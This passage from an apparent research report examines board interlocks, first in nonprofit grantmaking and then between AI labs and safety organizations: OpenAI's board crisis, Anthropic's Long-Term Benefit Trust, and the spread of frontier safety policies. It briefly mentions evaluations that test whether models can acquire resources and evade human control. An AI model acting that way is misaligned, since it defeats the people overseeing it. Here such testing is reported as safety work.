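Collaboration doesn't require similar behavior either. A shelter and a food bank may work together because they do different things. *How does a board of directors influence within‐ and cross‐sector nonprofit collaboration* suggests that directors help partnerships form by sharing information about possible partners, whom they know socially, and by using their knowledge of their own organization to make strategic decisions. Partners may also invite each other's staff onto their boards after they start working together, in which case the collaboration caused the board tie.

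One of these outcomes can also cause another. The foundation may have made the whistleblower policy a condition of its grant, or sharing a warehouse may have required both charities to use the same accounting system. A researcher who finds similar policies at charities that share directors therefore needs to check whether those charities also share funders or programs.

### Board ties and grants

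*International Grantmaking by American Foundations* (Tremblay-Boire 2015) reports that American foundations gave $52 billion in grants in 2012, about 16 percent of all private giving in the country. Because nonprofits compete for this money, researchers studying their board interlocks have used grants as the main outcome.

Esparza and Jeon studied 523 organizations that help homeless people. In *Interlocking Boards of Trustees and Grant Acquisition Among Homeless Service Organizations* (2013), they used interlocks from 1999 and 2003 to predict which organizations would obtain a grant for the first time in 2006. They concluded that the interlocks gave nonprofits access to information. The grants are unlikely to have created the interlocks, because the study measured interlocks at least three years before the grants and counted only first-time grants. But an organization might have recruited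 well-connected trustees in 2003 as part of a plan to grow, then hired someone to write grant applications and won the grant without using the trustees' contacts.

In *Network Connections and Competitively Awarded Funding* (2016), Faulk, Willems and colleagues examined 402 nonprofits and 68 foundations in one metropolitan area. Nonprofits were more successful at winning foundation grants if their boards had more connections to other nonprofits and foundations, and if they had what the researchers called status interlocks. Studying one area removes some regional differences. But large, respected nonprofits attract both grants and well-connected directors, so the result could reflect their reputation.

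Tremblay-Boire expected board ties between nonprofits and foundations to help nonprofits win grants, because the nonprofit could learn what the foundation wanted to support and the foundation could learn whether the nonprofit was competent. She also distinguished family foundations, which tend to choose grantees informally and through social connections, from independent foundations, which are often larger and rely more on formal evaluations. If personal contacts influence grants, a shared director should matter more at a family foundation. If a shared director mattered just as much at a foundation with strict formal procedures, the nonprofit's quality would be a more likely explanation for the grants.

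Contacts of this kind could also disadvantage nonprofits whose directors don't move in the same circles as funders. Paarlberg and coauthors raised this concern in *How you do or whom you know* (2017), a paper on board networks and grants from public foundations. In *The different effect of location on interlocking boards and rewards in grantmaking* (2017), they asked how an organization's position in the network interacts with its minority status to affect its access to grants. They noted that researchers had rarely tested ideas about networks in nonprofit grantmaking, although a large literature applied them to companies.

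Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, used American tax filings from 2010 to 2021 to compare nonprofits that had newly appointed business executives to their boards with similar ones that had not, and examined how the appointments related to nonprofits' ability to acquire and manage resources. Following the same organizations over time helps to separate the effect of an appointment from lasting differences between nonprofits. However, a nonprofit may recruit executives because it is about to start a fundraising campaign, and the campaign could then explain later changes in its resources. An executive's appointment also creates an interlock between the nonprofit and her company only if she sits on the company's board.

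### When a funder's officer joins the board

The hardest ties to interpret are those between a nonprofit and its funder. Suppose a foundation gives grants to 50 of 100 charities, and one of its officers joins the board of each charity it funds. The officers also sit on the foundation's board, so each appointment creates an interlock. The foundation favors one system for tracking clients' progress. Three years later, 25 of the 50 funded charities use that system, compared with 5 of the other 50.

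The gap is 40 percentage points. Let *g* be the effect of the grant, *s* the effect of the officer's seat, and *c* the gap that would have existed anyway because the foundation chose charities that were already inclined to track their results. If the effects simply add up, the data show only that:

*g* + *s* + *c* = 40

The officers may have persuaded the boards, which would make *s* equal to 40 and the others zero. The charities may instead have adopted the system because they wanted the foundation to renew their grants, and would have done so even if no officer had joined. Or they may have been planning to adopt it before they met the foundation. Each explanation, and any mixture of them, fits the data equally well.

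Adding charities that received a grant but no officer would not fully isolate the effect of a board seat, because the foundation decides where to place its officers. Suppose there are 50 of these charities, and 15 adopt the system. The adoption rate is then 30 percent with a grant alone and 50 percent with a grant and a seat, so the seat appears to add 20 percentage points. But the foundation may prefer to place officers at charities that welcome its advice or receive its largest grants, and these would be more likely to adopt the system anyway.

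The order of events also doesn't reliably show whether the seat led to the grant. The foundation might decide in January to support a charity, place an officer on the charity's board in March and pay the grant in June. An outsider would see the seat first and might conclude that it helped the charity win the money, although the foundation had already decided to give it.

To separate the effects of a foundation's grants from those of its board seats, researchers would need a case in which only one of them changed. For example, a foundation might withdraw all its officers from grantees' boards on legal advice but continue to fund the same charities. If new practices favored by the foundation then spread to these charities just as quickly as before, the money probably mattered more than the seats.

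Nonprofits that share directors are sometimes also linked by funding. Millot (2008), in *Deconstructing a Social Keiretsu in Public Education (II)*, described 35 people with overlapping seats at 12 American education funders and nonprofits. The wider network he criticized included large foundations, intermediaries that passed on money, and operators of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. He compared it to a keiretsu, a Japanese group of closely linked companies, and noted that it had no shareholders to challenge conflicts of interest. If the schools in such a network adopted the same teaching methods, a researcher could not tell from a list of directors whether the directors, the grants or a shared view of education was responsible.

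### Corporate giving in Minneapolis–St. Paul

Galaskiewicz and Wasserman studied gifts from 75 companies to 198 nonprofits in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The nonprofits reported how much each company had given them in 1980 and 1984. Only about 3 percent of the 14,850 possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit involved a gift in 1984. The researchers tested whether personal ties predicted the size of the 1984 gift, controlling for the company's 1980 gift to the same nonprofit and for the company's income.

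They measured ties among companies' giving officers, among chief executives and among nonprofits. For each kind of tie, they tested whether gifts in 1980 that involved an organization's contacts predicted its own gifts in 1984. The last column of the table is an odds ratio calculated from the published coefficients. It compares the odds of a large gift (at least $31,000) rather than a small one or none (under $3,000) between pairs with many such earlier gifts and pairs with few or none.

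| Whose ties | What counted as a tie | Odds ratio for a large gift |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' giving officers | Staff at both companies said they knew someone in the other's giving program | about 100 |
| Companies' chief executives | Both belonged to the same board or private club | about 90 |
| Nonprofits | They had at least one director in common | about 500 |

Only the ties between nonprofits are strictly board interlocks. Giving officers may know each other without sitting on any board. Two chief executives who serve on the same orchestra's board usually create an indirect interlock between their companies, but the measure counts two members of the same country club in the same way.

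The outcomes also differ. When a company supports a theater because its chief executive's friends do, a practice has spread between companies, though perhaps through a club rather than a board. When two nonprofits share directors, the interlock predicts whether a company that already supports one will also give money to the other. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman suggest that nonprofits learned from their directors which companies to approach. At most, then, one nonprofit copied another's choice of donor. The company might also have heard about the nonprofit from the shared director.

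Influence cannot plausibly explain odds ratios this large. The same calculation gives a ratio of more than 8,000 for nonprofits that the city's leading philanthropists rated highly compared with those they didn't. Large gifts probably went almost entirely to a few prominent nonprofits, whose directors were also likely to sit on other prominent boards. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman acknowledged that they had not controlled for a nonprofit's size, mission or professionalism, or for the prestige of its board. Like studies of campaign contributions, their tests also treat overlapping pairs as independent, although each nonprofit appears in 75 of them.

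The leading philanthropists were 30 men whom local leaders had named as instrumental in raising corporate giving. Companies gave more to nonprofits that these men rated highly, and whether the companies' executives knew the men made no significant difference. A good reputation could therefore attract many donors who had no contact with one another. All three kinds of tie still predicted gifts when Galaskiewicz and Wasserman controlled for the philanthropists' ratings. But they controlled only for whether a nonprofit's rating was in the upper or lower half, which would not distinguish a famous museum from a respected local clinic.

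Better evidence of influence is that the ties of giving officers and nonprofits mattered more when the company had given the nonprofit little or nothing in 1980. If ties provided information, as they seemed to in Haunschild and Beckman's study of acquisitions, they would matter less to a company that had supported a nonprofit for years and had less need of other people's opinions. However, companies that already gave generously also had less room to increase their gifts.

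Galaskiewicz and Wasserman went further and concluded that ties had the opposite effect when the company had already made a large gift. They seem to have misread their model. The estimates they cite adjust main effects that are several times larger. Added together, the two sets of estimates imply that ties still predicted larger gifts from these companies, but less strongly.

They also hesitated to apply their findings to other cities. Companies in Minneapolis–St. Paul had a national reputation for giving, and local campaigns to encourage it may have brought giving officers and chief executives together more than usual. Government cuts in the early 1980s had also put companies under pressure to give more.

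### Quality management and governance policies

The adoption of a management program is a closer parallel to the spread of poison pills. In *Customization Or Conformity*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied total quality management, a method for reducing errors and improving performance, at more than 2,700 American hospitals. Researchers sometimes cite this work alongside studies of interlocks, but it measured ties between hospitals through alliances and membership of the same hospital system, not through shared directors. A system's head office can tell its hospitals to adopt a program, and an alliance can offer all its members the same training, so the program could spread between hospitals with separate boards.

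Hospitals that adopted early tended to adapt the program to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to use the standard version, which gained them legitimacy. Westphal and colleagues also expected ties to work differently at the two stages. An early adopter with many partners that had the program could learn from them how to adapt it, so its own version would be less standard. A late adopter with many such partners would feel more pressure to copy them. The results supported these predictions. As with golden parachutes, a study that recorded only who had adopted the program would have missed this difference.

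In *Nonprofit Board Governance Policy Adoption*, Yoon directly examined governance policies and actual board interlocks at public charities in three cities in upstate New York in 2008 and 2014. She found that having interlocks was one of the factors that predicted policy adoption. This is the most relevant study of whether practices spread between nonprofit boards. However, having interlocks is weaker evidence of transmission than having ties to prior adopters, because larger charities usually have both more interlocks and more staff to write policies.

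Regulation is another likely reason charities adopt the same policies. *Financial Transactions with Your Board* notes that the annual tax form for American nonprofits asks whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy. Charities may adopt one to avoid answering "no", regardless of who sits on their boards. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Cultures of Nonprofit Trusteeship* adds that a nonprofit's region and the standards of its field shape how its board behaves. Two hospitals in Syracuse might therefore have boards that behave similarly without sharing a director.

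None of this research establishes that a shared director caused a nonprofit to adopt a practice or receive a grant. The best studies measure ties before the outcome or follow organizations over time, but the nonprofits in all of them chose their own directors. A literature search found no natural experiment on nonprofit interlocks comparable to the studies of company directors who died or reached retirement age.

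Many nonprofits limit directors to a fixed number of years, and American tax filings list directors by name. Researchers could use these term limits and filings to test whether two charities become less likely to adopt each other's policies after a shared director reaches her limit at one of them. As with retirement ages, they would need to use the date her term was due to end and compare these charities with others that lost a director who held no other seat.

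## People who sat on the boards of AI labs and safety organizations

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board still controls it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a company, but a trust with no financial stake in it can elect most of its directors. Both have drawn directors or trustees from safety organizations, meaning nonprofits, funders and evaluators whose stated work is reducing risks from AI. There are too few of these people for the statistical tests researchers use on thousands of companies. But enough is public about some ties to ask which organization had a practice first, whether the other adopted it during the tie, and whether the shared person took part in the decision.

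### Which ties are board interlocks

A director with a voting seat helps decide what a lab does, while a trustee who appoints directors affects the lab mainly through the people she chooses. A lab can ignore an adviser, a funder can withhold the next grant, and a former employee may have influence only through her old contacts. The studies of companies measured voting seats, so their results are a poor guide to the other four ties.

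Few of the well-known ties between AI labs and safety organizations involve one person sitting on both boards. The closest example is Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who was a director of OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and, for part of that time, a trustee of the British charity Effective Ventures. The charity housed projects of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and regards AI as one of the largest risks to humanity. It was only partly a safety organization, since it also supported work on poverty and animal welfare.

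Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute that studies AI policy. She was an employee of CSET rather than a board member, so she did not link the two organizations' boards. She and Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. There is no public record of either director bringing a practice from these organizations to OpenAI.

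### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

The best-documented tie began in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. According to the funder's *OpenAI general support* (2017), he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Unlike many companies that share a director, Open Philanthropy wanted the tie itself, and it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research its money would pay for.

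Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, which would have given him far more contact with the company than a typical director has. He expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

OpenAI pursued alignment research while Holden Karnofsky was a director, but it already employed people who cared about the subject. Two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced its grant to OpenAI. The two researchers could have increased OpenAI's work on alignment without the board's help, and Karnofsky could have influenced them at home.

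Dates help more in explaining how OpenAI's views on openness changed. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, and Open Philanthropy disagreed because some breakthroughs might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Before Open Philanthropy made the grant, it noticed OpenAI moving toward its position and no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It also chose OpenAI partly because the two organizations' leaders seemed to share values, which is a selection effect. In April 2018, a year after Karnofsky joined the board, OpenAI published a charter in which it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. As a shared director, Karnofsky may have hastened the change, but he can't have started it by joining the board.

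Influence could also run from the lab to the funder. A researcher who applied Haunschild's design for studying acquisitions to Karnofsky would ask what Open Philanthropy copied from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to improve its understanding of AI research and help it form relationships with leading researchers. It planned to review whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or its own thinking.

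OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant announcement before Open Philanthropy published it. Such a review can correct errors, but it also lets a grantee tone down criticism. The published announcement still describes the earlier disagreement about openness. Without the draft that OpenAI's staff saw, outsiders cannot tell whether the review softened the wording.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother helped found Anthropic. He joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. A list of current directors would not show the marriage or his earlier board seat, although either could matter more than one person sitting on two boards.

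### Criticism from a director

In October 2023, CSET published a paper Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It discussed how ChatGPT's release had pushed other companies to hurry, and presented Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot as a costly sign of restraint. The *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner that the paper could harm the company while federal regulators were investigating it. She defended the paper as academic work. OpenAI's leaders then discussed whether to remove her from the board.

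OpenAI's pressure on Toner is the clearest known case of a lab pressuring a policy researcher who sat on its board. The pressure came too late to change her paper, which had been harder on OpenAI than on its rival, the opposite of what one would expect if her seat had made her lenient. But another researcher in her position might leave out similar criticism to avoid an argument, and outsiders would never know. Toner's seat also seems to have made her criticism more damaging, since OpenAI would have worried much less about an ordinary academic's view of ChatGPT.

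Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. Managers can't adopt a poison pill without telling the board, but if they can release a product without doing so, a director's experience of safe releases is of little use. OpenAI published its first full frontier safety policy, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, only after Toner and McCauley had left.

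### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner and McCauley voted for the dismissal with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. The other two of the six directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The directors with ties to safety organizations therefore cast half of the votes for dismissal and needed two colleagues without such ties.

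OpenAI's board had more power than most company boards, and four directors could formally decide who ran the company. OpenAI was a nonprofit, so no shareholders could vote the directors out, and its investors had put their money into a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

The staff and investors could still make the decision very damaging. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote. Many employees also hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. The other three directors still had a majority on the four-member board, but if they had held out, the lab might have lost almost all its staff.

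Within five days, the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. In return, Altman accepted an outside investigation and came back without his board seat. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

These events are strong evidence that a board majority may not be enough when a lab's employees can all leave together for a rival with money and computers. Nonprofit directors rarely need approval from anyone outside the board, but OpenAI's directors needed their staff's approval. Staff approval should matter less for smaller decisions, since few engineers would resign because a director proposed an outside test of a model, just as few employees would resign over a poison pill.

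The case is limited evidence on whether boards can dismiss a popular chief executive, because the directors gave the staff little explanation and seem to have been unprepared for the reaction. A board with published evidence and a successor whom the staff respected might have prevailed. It was also not a clean test of whether safety practices spread through directors, since WilmerHale found that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

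Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate them. They wrote from firsthand knowledge, but they also had reason to blame the company's structure more than their own handling of the dismissal.

### OpenAI's foundation and company

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. At the time, everyone on the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board. Kolter attended the company's board meetings as an observer.

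Counting these shared directors as interlocks would produce many ties but would not show whether behavior spread between the organizations. The foundation controls the company, so a policy that appears at both may be a single decision by the same people. The Taiwanese study of tax avoidance had a similar difficulty with companies in the same corporate family.

The overlap matters more for oversight because, if the company wants to release a risky model, most of the foundation directors who could object will already have considered the plan as company directors. Kolter has no vote at the company, but he chairs the foundation's safety and security committee, which can stop a release. That role may give him more influence over safety than a single vote on the company's board would, and a study that counted only voting seats would leave it out.

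### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors, rising to a majority within four years. Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain major changes to the company.

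Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares this to how hospitals choose directors. New trustees may resemble the old ones, as on other boards that choose their own members. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company before making an appointment.

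The trustees do not vote on Anthropic's decisions. Suppose a trustee runs a research institute that has developed a good method for testing models. He can advise Anthropic's managers to use it, though they may ignore him, or he can help elect directors who already favor it. If he helped elect them, those directors would bring the method to Anthropic, and his post at the institute would matter only because it influenced whom he chose.

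The Trust has also not always held a majority of the occupied board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written under a pseudonym in October 2026, listed who elected the director for each of the seven seats. The common shareholders chose Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares chose one director, and the Trust could choose four. But one of the Trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could usually break a tie. The trustees could have regained their majority by filling the seat.

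Anthropic changed these rules for its sale of shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a new class of stock gives the seven co-founders, together, 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. That includes the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the seven seats now work:

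| Seats | Who elects them |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust alone |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of votes |
| One | The Trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

The founders will probably control that committee. If it refuses the Trust's candidates for the last seat, the Trust can be sure of only three directors, one short of a majority. The Trust also can't remove the seventh director without the committee's consent, so that director has less reason to follow the trustees.

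Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, says in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that the changes "watered down" the Trust's authority, though he does not think they fundamentally changed how the company works. Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluding that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal role in overruling the Trust, while OpenAI's staff could overrule their board only by threatening to leave.

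Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility that this would let shareholders override the Trust. loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The clause would be a safeguard against a reckless trustee if the required majority were high, but a low threshold would leave the Trust dependent on investors' goodwill.

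### The trustees and their other posts

The table lists the trustees Anthropic had announced by late October 2026 and their main posts when they joined.

| Trustee | Time on the Trust | Main post on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive, RAND Corporation |
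| Zach Robinson | From 2023; left by October 2026 | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US |
| Kanika Bahl | From 2023; left by October 2026 | Chief executive, Evidence Action |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Fellow, Brookings Institution |
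| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Professor of astrophysics, Harvard University |

Only Christiano's Alignment Research Center was clearly a safety organization. RAND and the Center for a New American Security study AI among many other security issues, and Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative work on global health. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one seat was still vacant when Stubbs joined.

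The evaluations team at Christiano's center tested whether AI models could do dangerous things such as acquire resources and evade human control. Anthropic could have copied this practice, but it did not need a trustee from the center to learn about it, because the team had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI by March 2023, six months before Anthropic announced the Trust. The case for Christiano's influence as a trustee is stronger for frontier safety policies, because the center's staff helped develop the idea and Anthropic published its own policy in the same month that it announced the Trust. But any effect of his seat is hard to separate from the effect of the staff's direct contact with the company.

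The tie also created a possible conflict for the center. Its team evaluated models from several labs while its founder, Christiano, helped oversee one of them, Anthropic. This would have made a critical report on Anthropic awkward for him and a lenient one suspicious. The evaluations team became a separate organization, METR, in late 2023, and Christiano left the Trust the following April to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. There is no public evidence that his position softened any of the team's findings, but outsiders can't know what the team would have written if he hadn't held it.

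Matheny had left the Trust in December 2023, according to Anthropic, to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. His departure shows that at least one organization considered even an indirect role at a lab a risk to its independence.

Before Fontaine joined the Trust in 2025, researchers at his center and Anthropic's leaders had both argued for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. If the two organizations now make similar recommendations, the similarity predates his appointment. Anthropic may have welcomed him partly because they already agreed.

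The directors whom the Trust has elected are even less likely to bring in practices from safety organizations. loops lists Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. They may be good at overseeing risk, and Narasimhan's company has to test its products before selling them. But any safety practice they bring in is more likely to come from the drug industry or government than from a group like Christiano's.

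### The case for capture and the reply

Capture would mean that a safety organization serves a lab's interests when it should be checking the lab. Meredith Whittaker, a technology researcher who now leads the Signal Foundation, argued in 2021 that a few companies control the computing power and data that AI research needs, so researchers who depend on those companies have reason to avoid criticizing them. Safety organizations that need access to unreleased models are in a similar position. A board seat or trusteeship adds personal loyalty and a reputation to protect.

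Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of effective altruism, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that the movement's donors had supported both AI labs and the organizations that define AI safety. In her view, this directed talent and money toward speculative disasters and away from harms that AI systems already cause. This is closer to coordination than to capture, because a lab doesn't have to pressure a safety organization if the same circle sets the agenda for both.

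The first trustees' backgrounds give her argument some support. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Three of the five people Anthropic chose to oversee its board had ties to Karnofsky, the husband of its president, or to organizations he had helped create. In 2023, however, few people had thought seriously about catastrophic risks from AI, and many of them knew one another, so a search for expertise alone might have produced a similar list.

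Labs came closest to coordinating during the crisis at OpenAI. Reuters reported that the board asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and raised the possibility of merging with Anthropic, and that he declined. A merger would have united two leading competitors in a few days. But the board needed a chief executive who understood the technology and already knew OpenAI, so Amodei was an obvious candidate whether or not any directors belonged to his circle.

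Open Philanthropy had made the opposing case in 2017, arguing that a few leading labs would shape how AI developed, so close involvement with one was among the best ways to increase work on safety. A funder that kept its distance would avoid blame for a lab's actions but have no influence over them. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his seat on OpenAI's board had been a way to help with the company's governance at a crucial early stage. His argument depends on the seat having changed something, and there is little public evidence that it did. Supporters can point out that directors do much of their work by raising questions in private, which would leave little evidence even if it succeeded.

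Toner's conduct is a better answer to the charge of capture. She helped write a paper that criticized the lab she oversaw, then voted to dismiss its chief executive and lost her own seat as a result. She had no shares in OpenAI, which may have made this easier. The episode also weakens Open Philanthropy's case for board seats, because it suggests that a director who resists capture may not keep her influence for long.

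Cuéllar's move is harder to defend against the charge. Anthropic hired him as its first chief global affairs officer about seven months after he became a trustee. The Trust's rules bar trustees from owning shares, but evidently not from taking a senior job at the company. A trustee who hopes for a job has reason to please Anthropic's managers, much like the directors seeking more seats in Levit and Malenko's model. No public evidence suggests that Cuéllar acted on such a motive, and his experience in law and diplomacy would have made him attractive to Anthropic anyway. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining the company would reduce this concern.

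Choosing trustees from outside the safety movement reduces the risk that Gebru described. However, Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke and Stubbs owe little to the circle around Karnofsky, but they probably also know less than Christiano did about telling whether a model is dangerous. They will depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks, which gives the company another way to influence the people who choose its directors.

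## The spread of safety policies among AI labs

Frontier safety policies are more like the poison pill than anything else AI labs have adopted. A lab either has one or doesn't, and the published text is dated. Davis compared when companies adopted pills with how many ties they had at the time to earlier adopters, and a researcher can try the same with labs.

Anthropic published the first safety policy on September 19, 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR was called ARC Evals until it separated from Christiano's research center.

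The table gives the date of each company's first public version of its safety policy, which was a draft at OpenAI and xAI. Private companies such as Magic disclose less about their boards, so "None known" is weak evidence that they have no interlocks.

| Company | First policy | Director or trustee then shared with a prior adopter or safety organization |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Christiano, a trustee |
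| OpenAI | December 2023 | None (Toner and McCauley had left in November) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | None known |
| Naver | June 2024 | None known |
| Magic | July 2024 | None known |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI | Around February 2025 | None known |

Davis's method doesn't work here because it needs some companies with ties to earlier adopters and some without. None of the eleven later adopters is known to have had such a tie, so the data can't show what difference one would have made, but they do show that a practice can reach most of an industry without shared directors.

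Two ties come close. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, after Microsoft invested in it in 2024. But the two companies published their policies at about the same time, so neither was a prior adopter. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, co-founded the AI company Inflection and stayed on its board when most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. Inflection had not published a policy when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such policies. By then it had largely stopped competing to build the most capable models, so it had less need of one.

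OpenAI is harder to classify. In October 2023, while Toner and McCauley were still directors, it announced that a new team would write a policy on catastrophic risks. They may have encouraged this work, but neither sat on Anthropic's board.

### A deadline in Paris

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies when they signed. All twelve adopters are among the twenty signatories, so the signatories' adoption rate can be calculated as it was for the poison pill.

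| Period | Signatories without a policy at the start | Adopted one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to the Seoul summit | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| After the summit to January 2025 | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Around February 2025 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| After that to December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly half of the remaining companies adopted a policy within a few weeks of the deadline, and none did in the rest of the year. The deadline is a common cause, like the Household ruling on poison pills, and it explains the timing better than any tie between boards could. It doesn't explain the first three policies. Those companies had already done what the commitments required, so signing was easy for them.

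Eight signatories missed the deadline and, at the end of 2025, still had no policy that METR counted. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A director might have influenced which companies kept their promise, but so might the size of their safety staff or whether they were building very capable models.

### Advice, laws and imitation

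Safety organizations helped create the first policy. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. When it announced the policy, Anthropic also thanked ARC Evals for advice on testing whether models could act autonomously. This is unusually direct evidence that a practice passed from a safety organization to a lab. But Anthropic credited Christiano's research group, not his role as a trustee.

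Other labs can get the same advice from METR, whose *Published company policies* offers example drafts and invites labs to discuss their own. If several labs accept, their policies will resemble one another for the same reason that two companies that hired the same law firm had similar poison pills.

Governments also encouraged the policies before the Seoul summit. Ahead of its own summit in November 2023, the UK government argued that publishing safety policies would help companies share good practice, and suggested what the policies might contain. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI published its own policy a month after the UK summit, so the timing fits government pressure as well as imitation of Anthropic.

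Laws came too late to force any of the twelve first policies. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Some companies may have acted early because they expected regulation. But according to Anthropic (2026), the policies also influenced the laws, so similarities between the two don't show which came first. From now on, a large lab's policy will be weak evidence that other labs influenced it, just as a company's audit committee is weak evidence of influence once a stock exchange requires one.

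Staff can also carry ideas between labs, but the best-known moves before 2025 were from OpenAI to Anthropic, which already had a safety policy. Someone moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would have been more likely to spread it. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy as an employee. He had left OpenAI's board in 2021, two years before any lab had such a policy.

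The simplest channel is open imitation. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top," and in 2026 it claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and published its framework days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI also write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

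Companies copied the general idea more than the details. In METR's 2025 count, all twelve policies covered safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds. If a frontier safety policy must link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, the documents from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA arguably don't qualify. Eight policies gave conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to bring out models' full abilities during testing.

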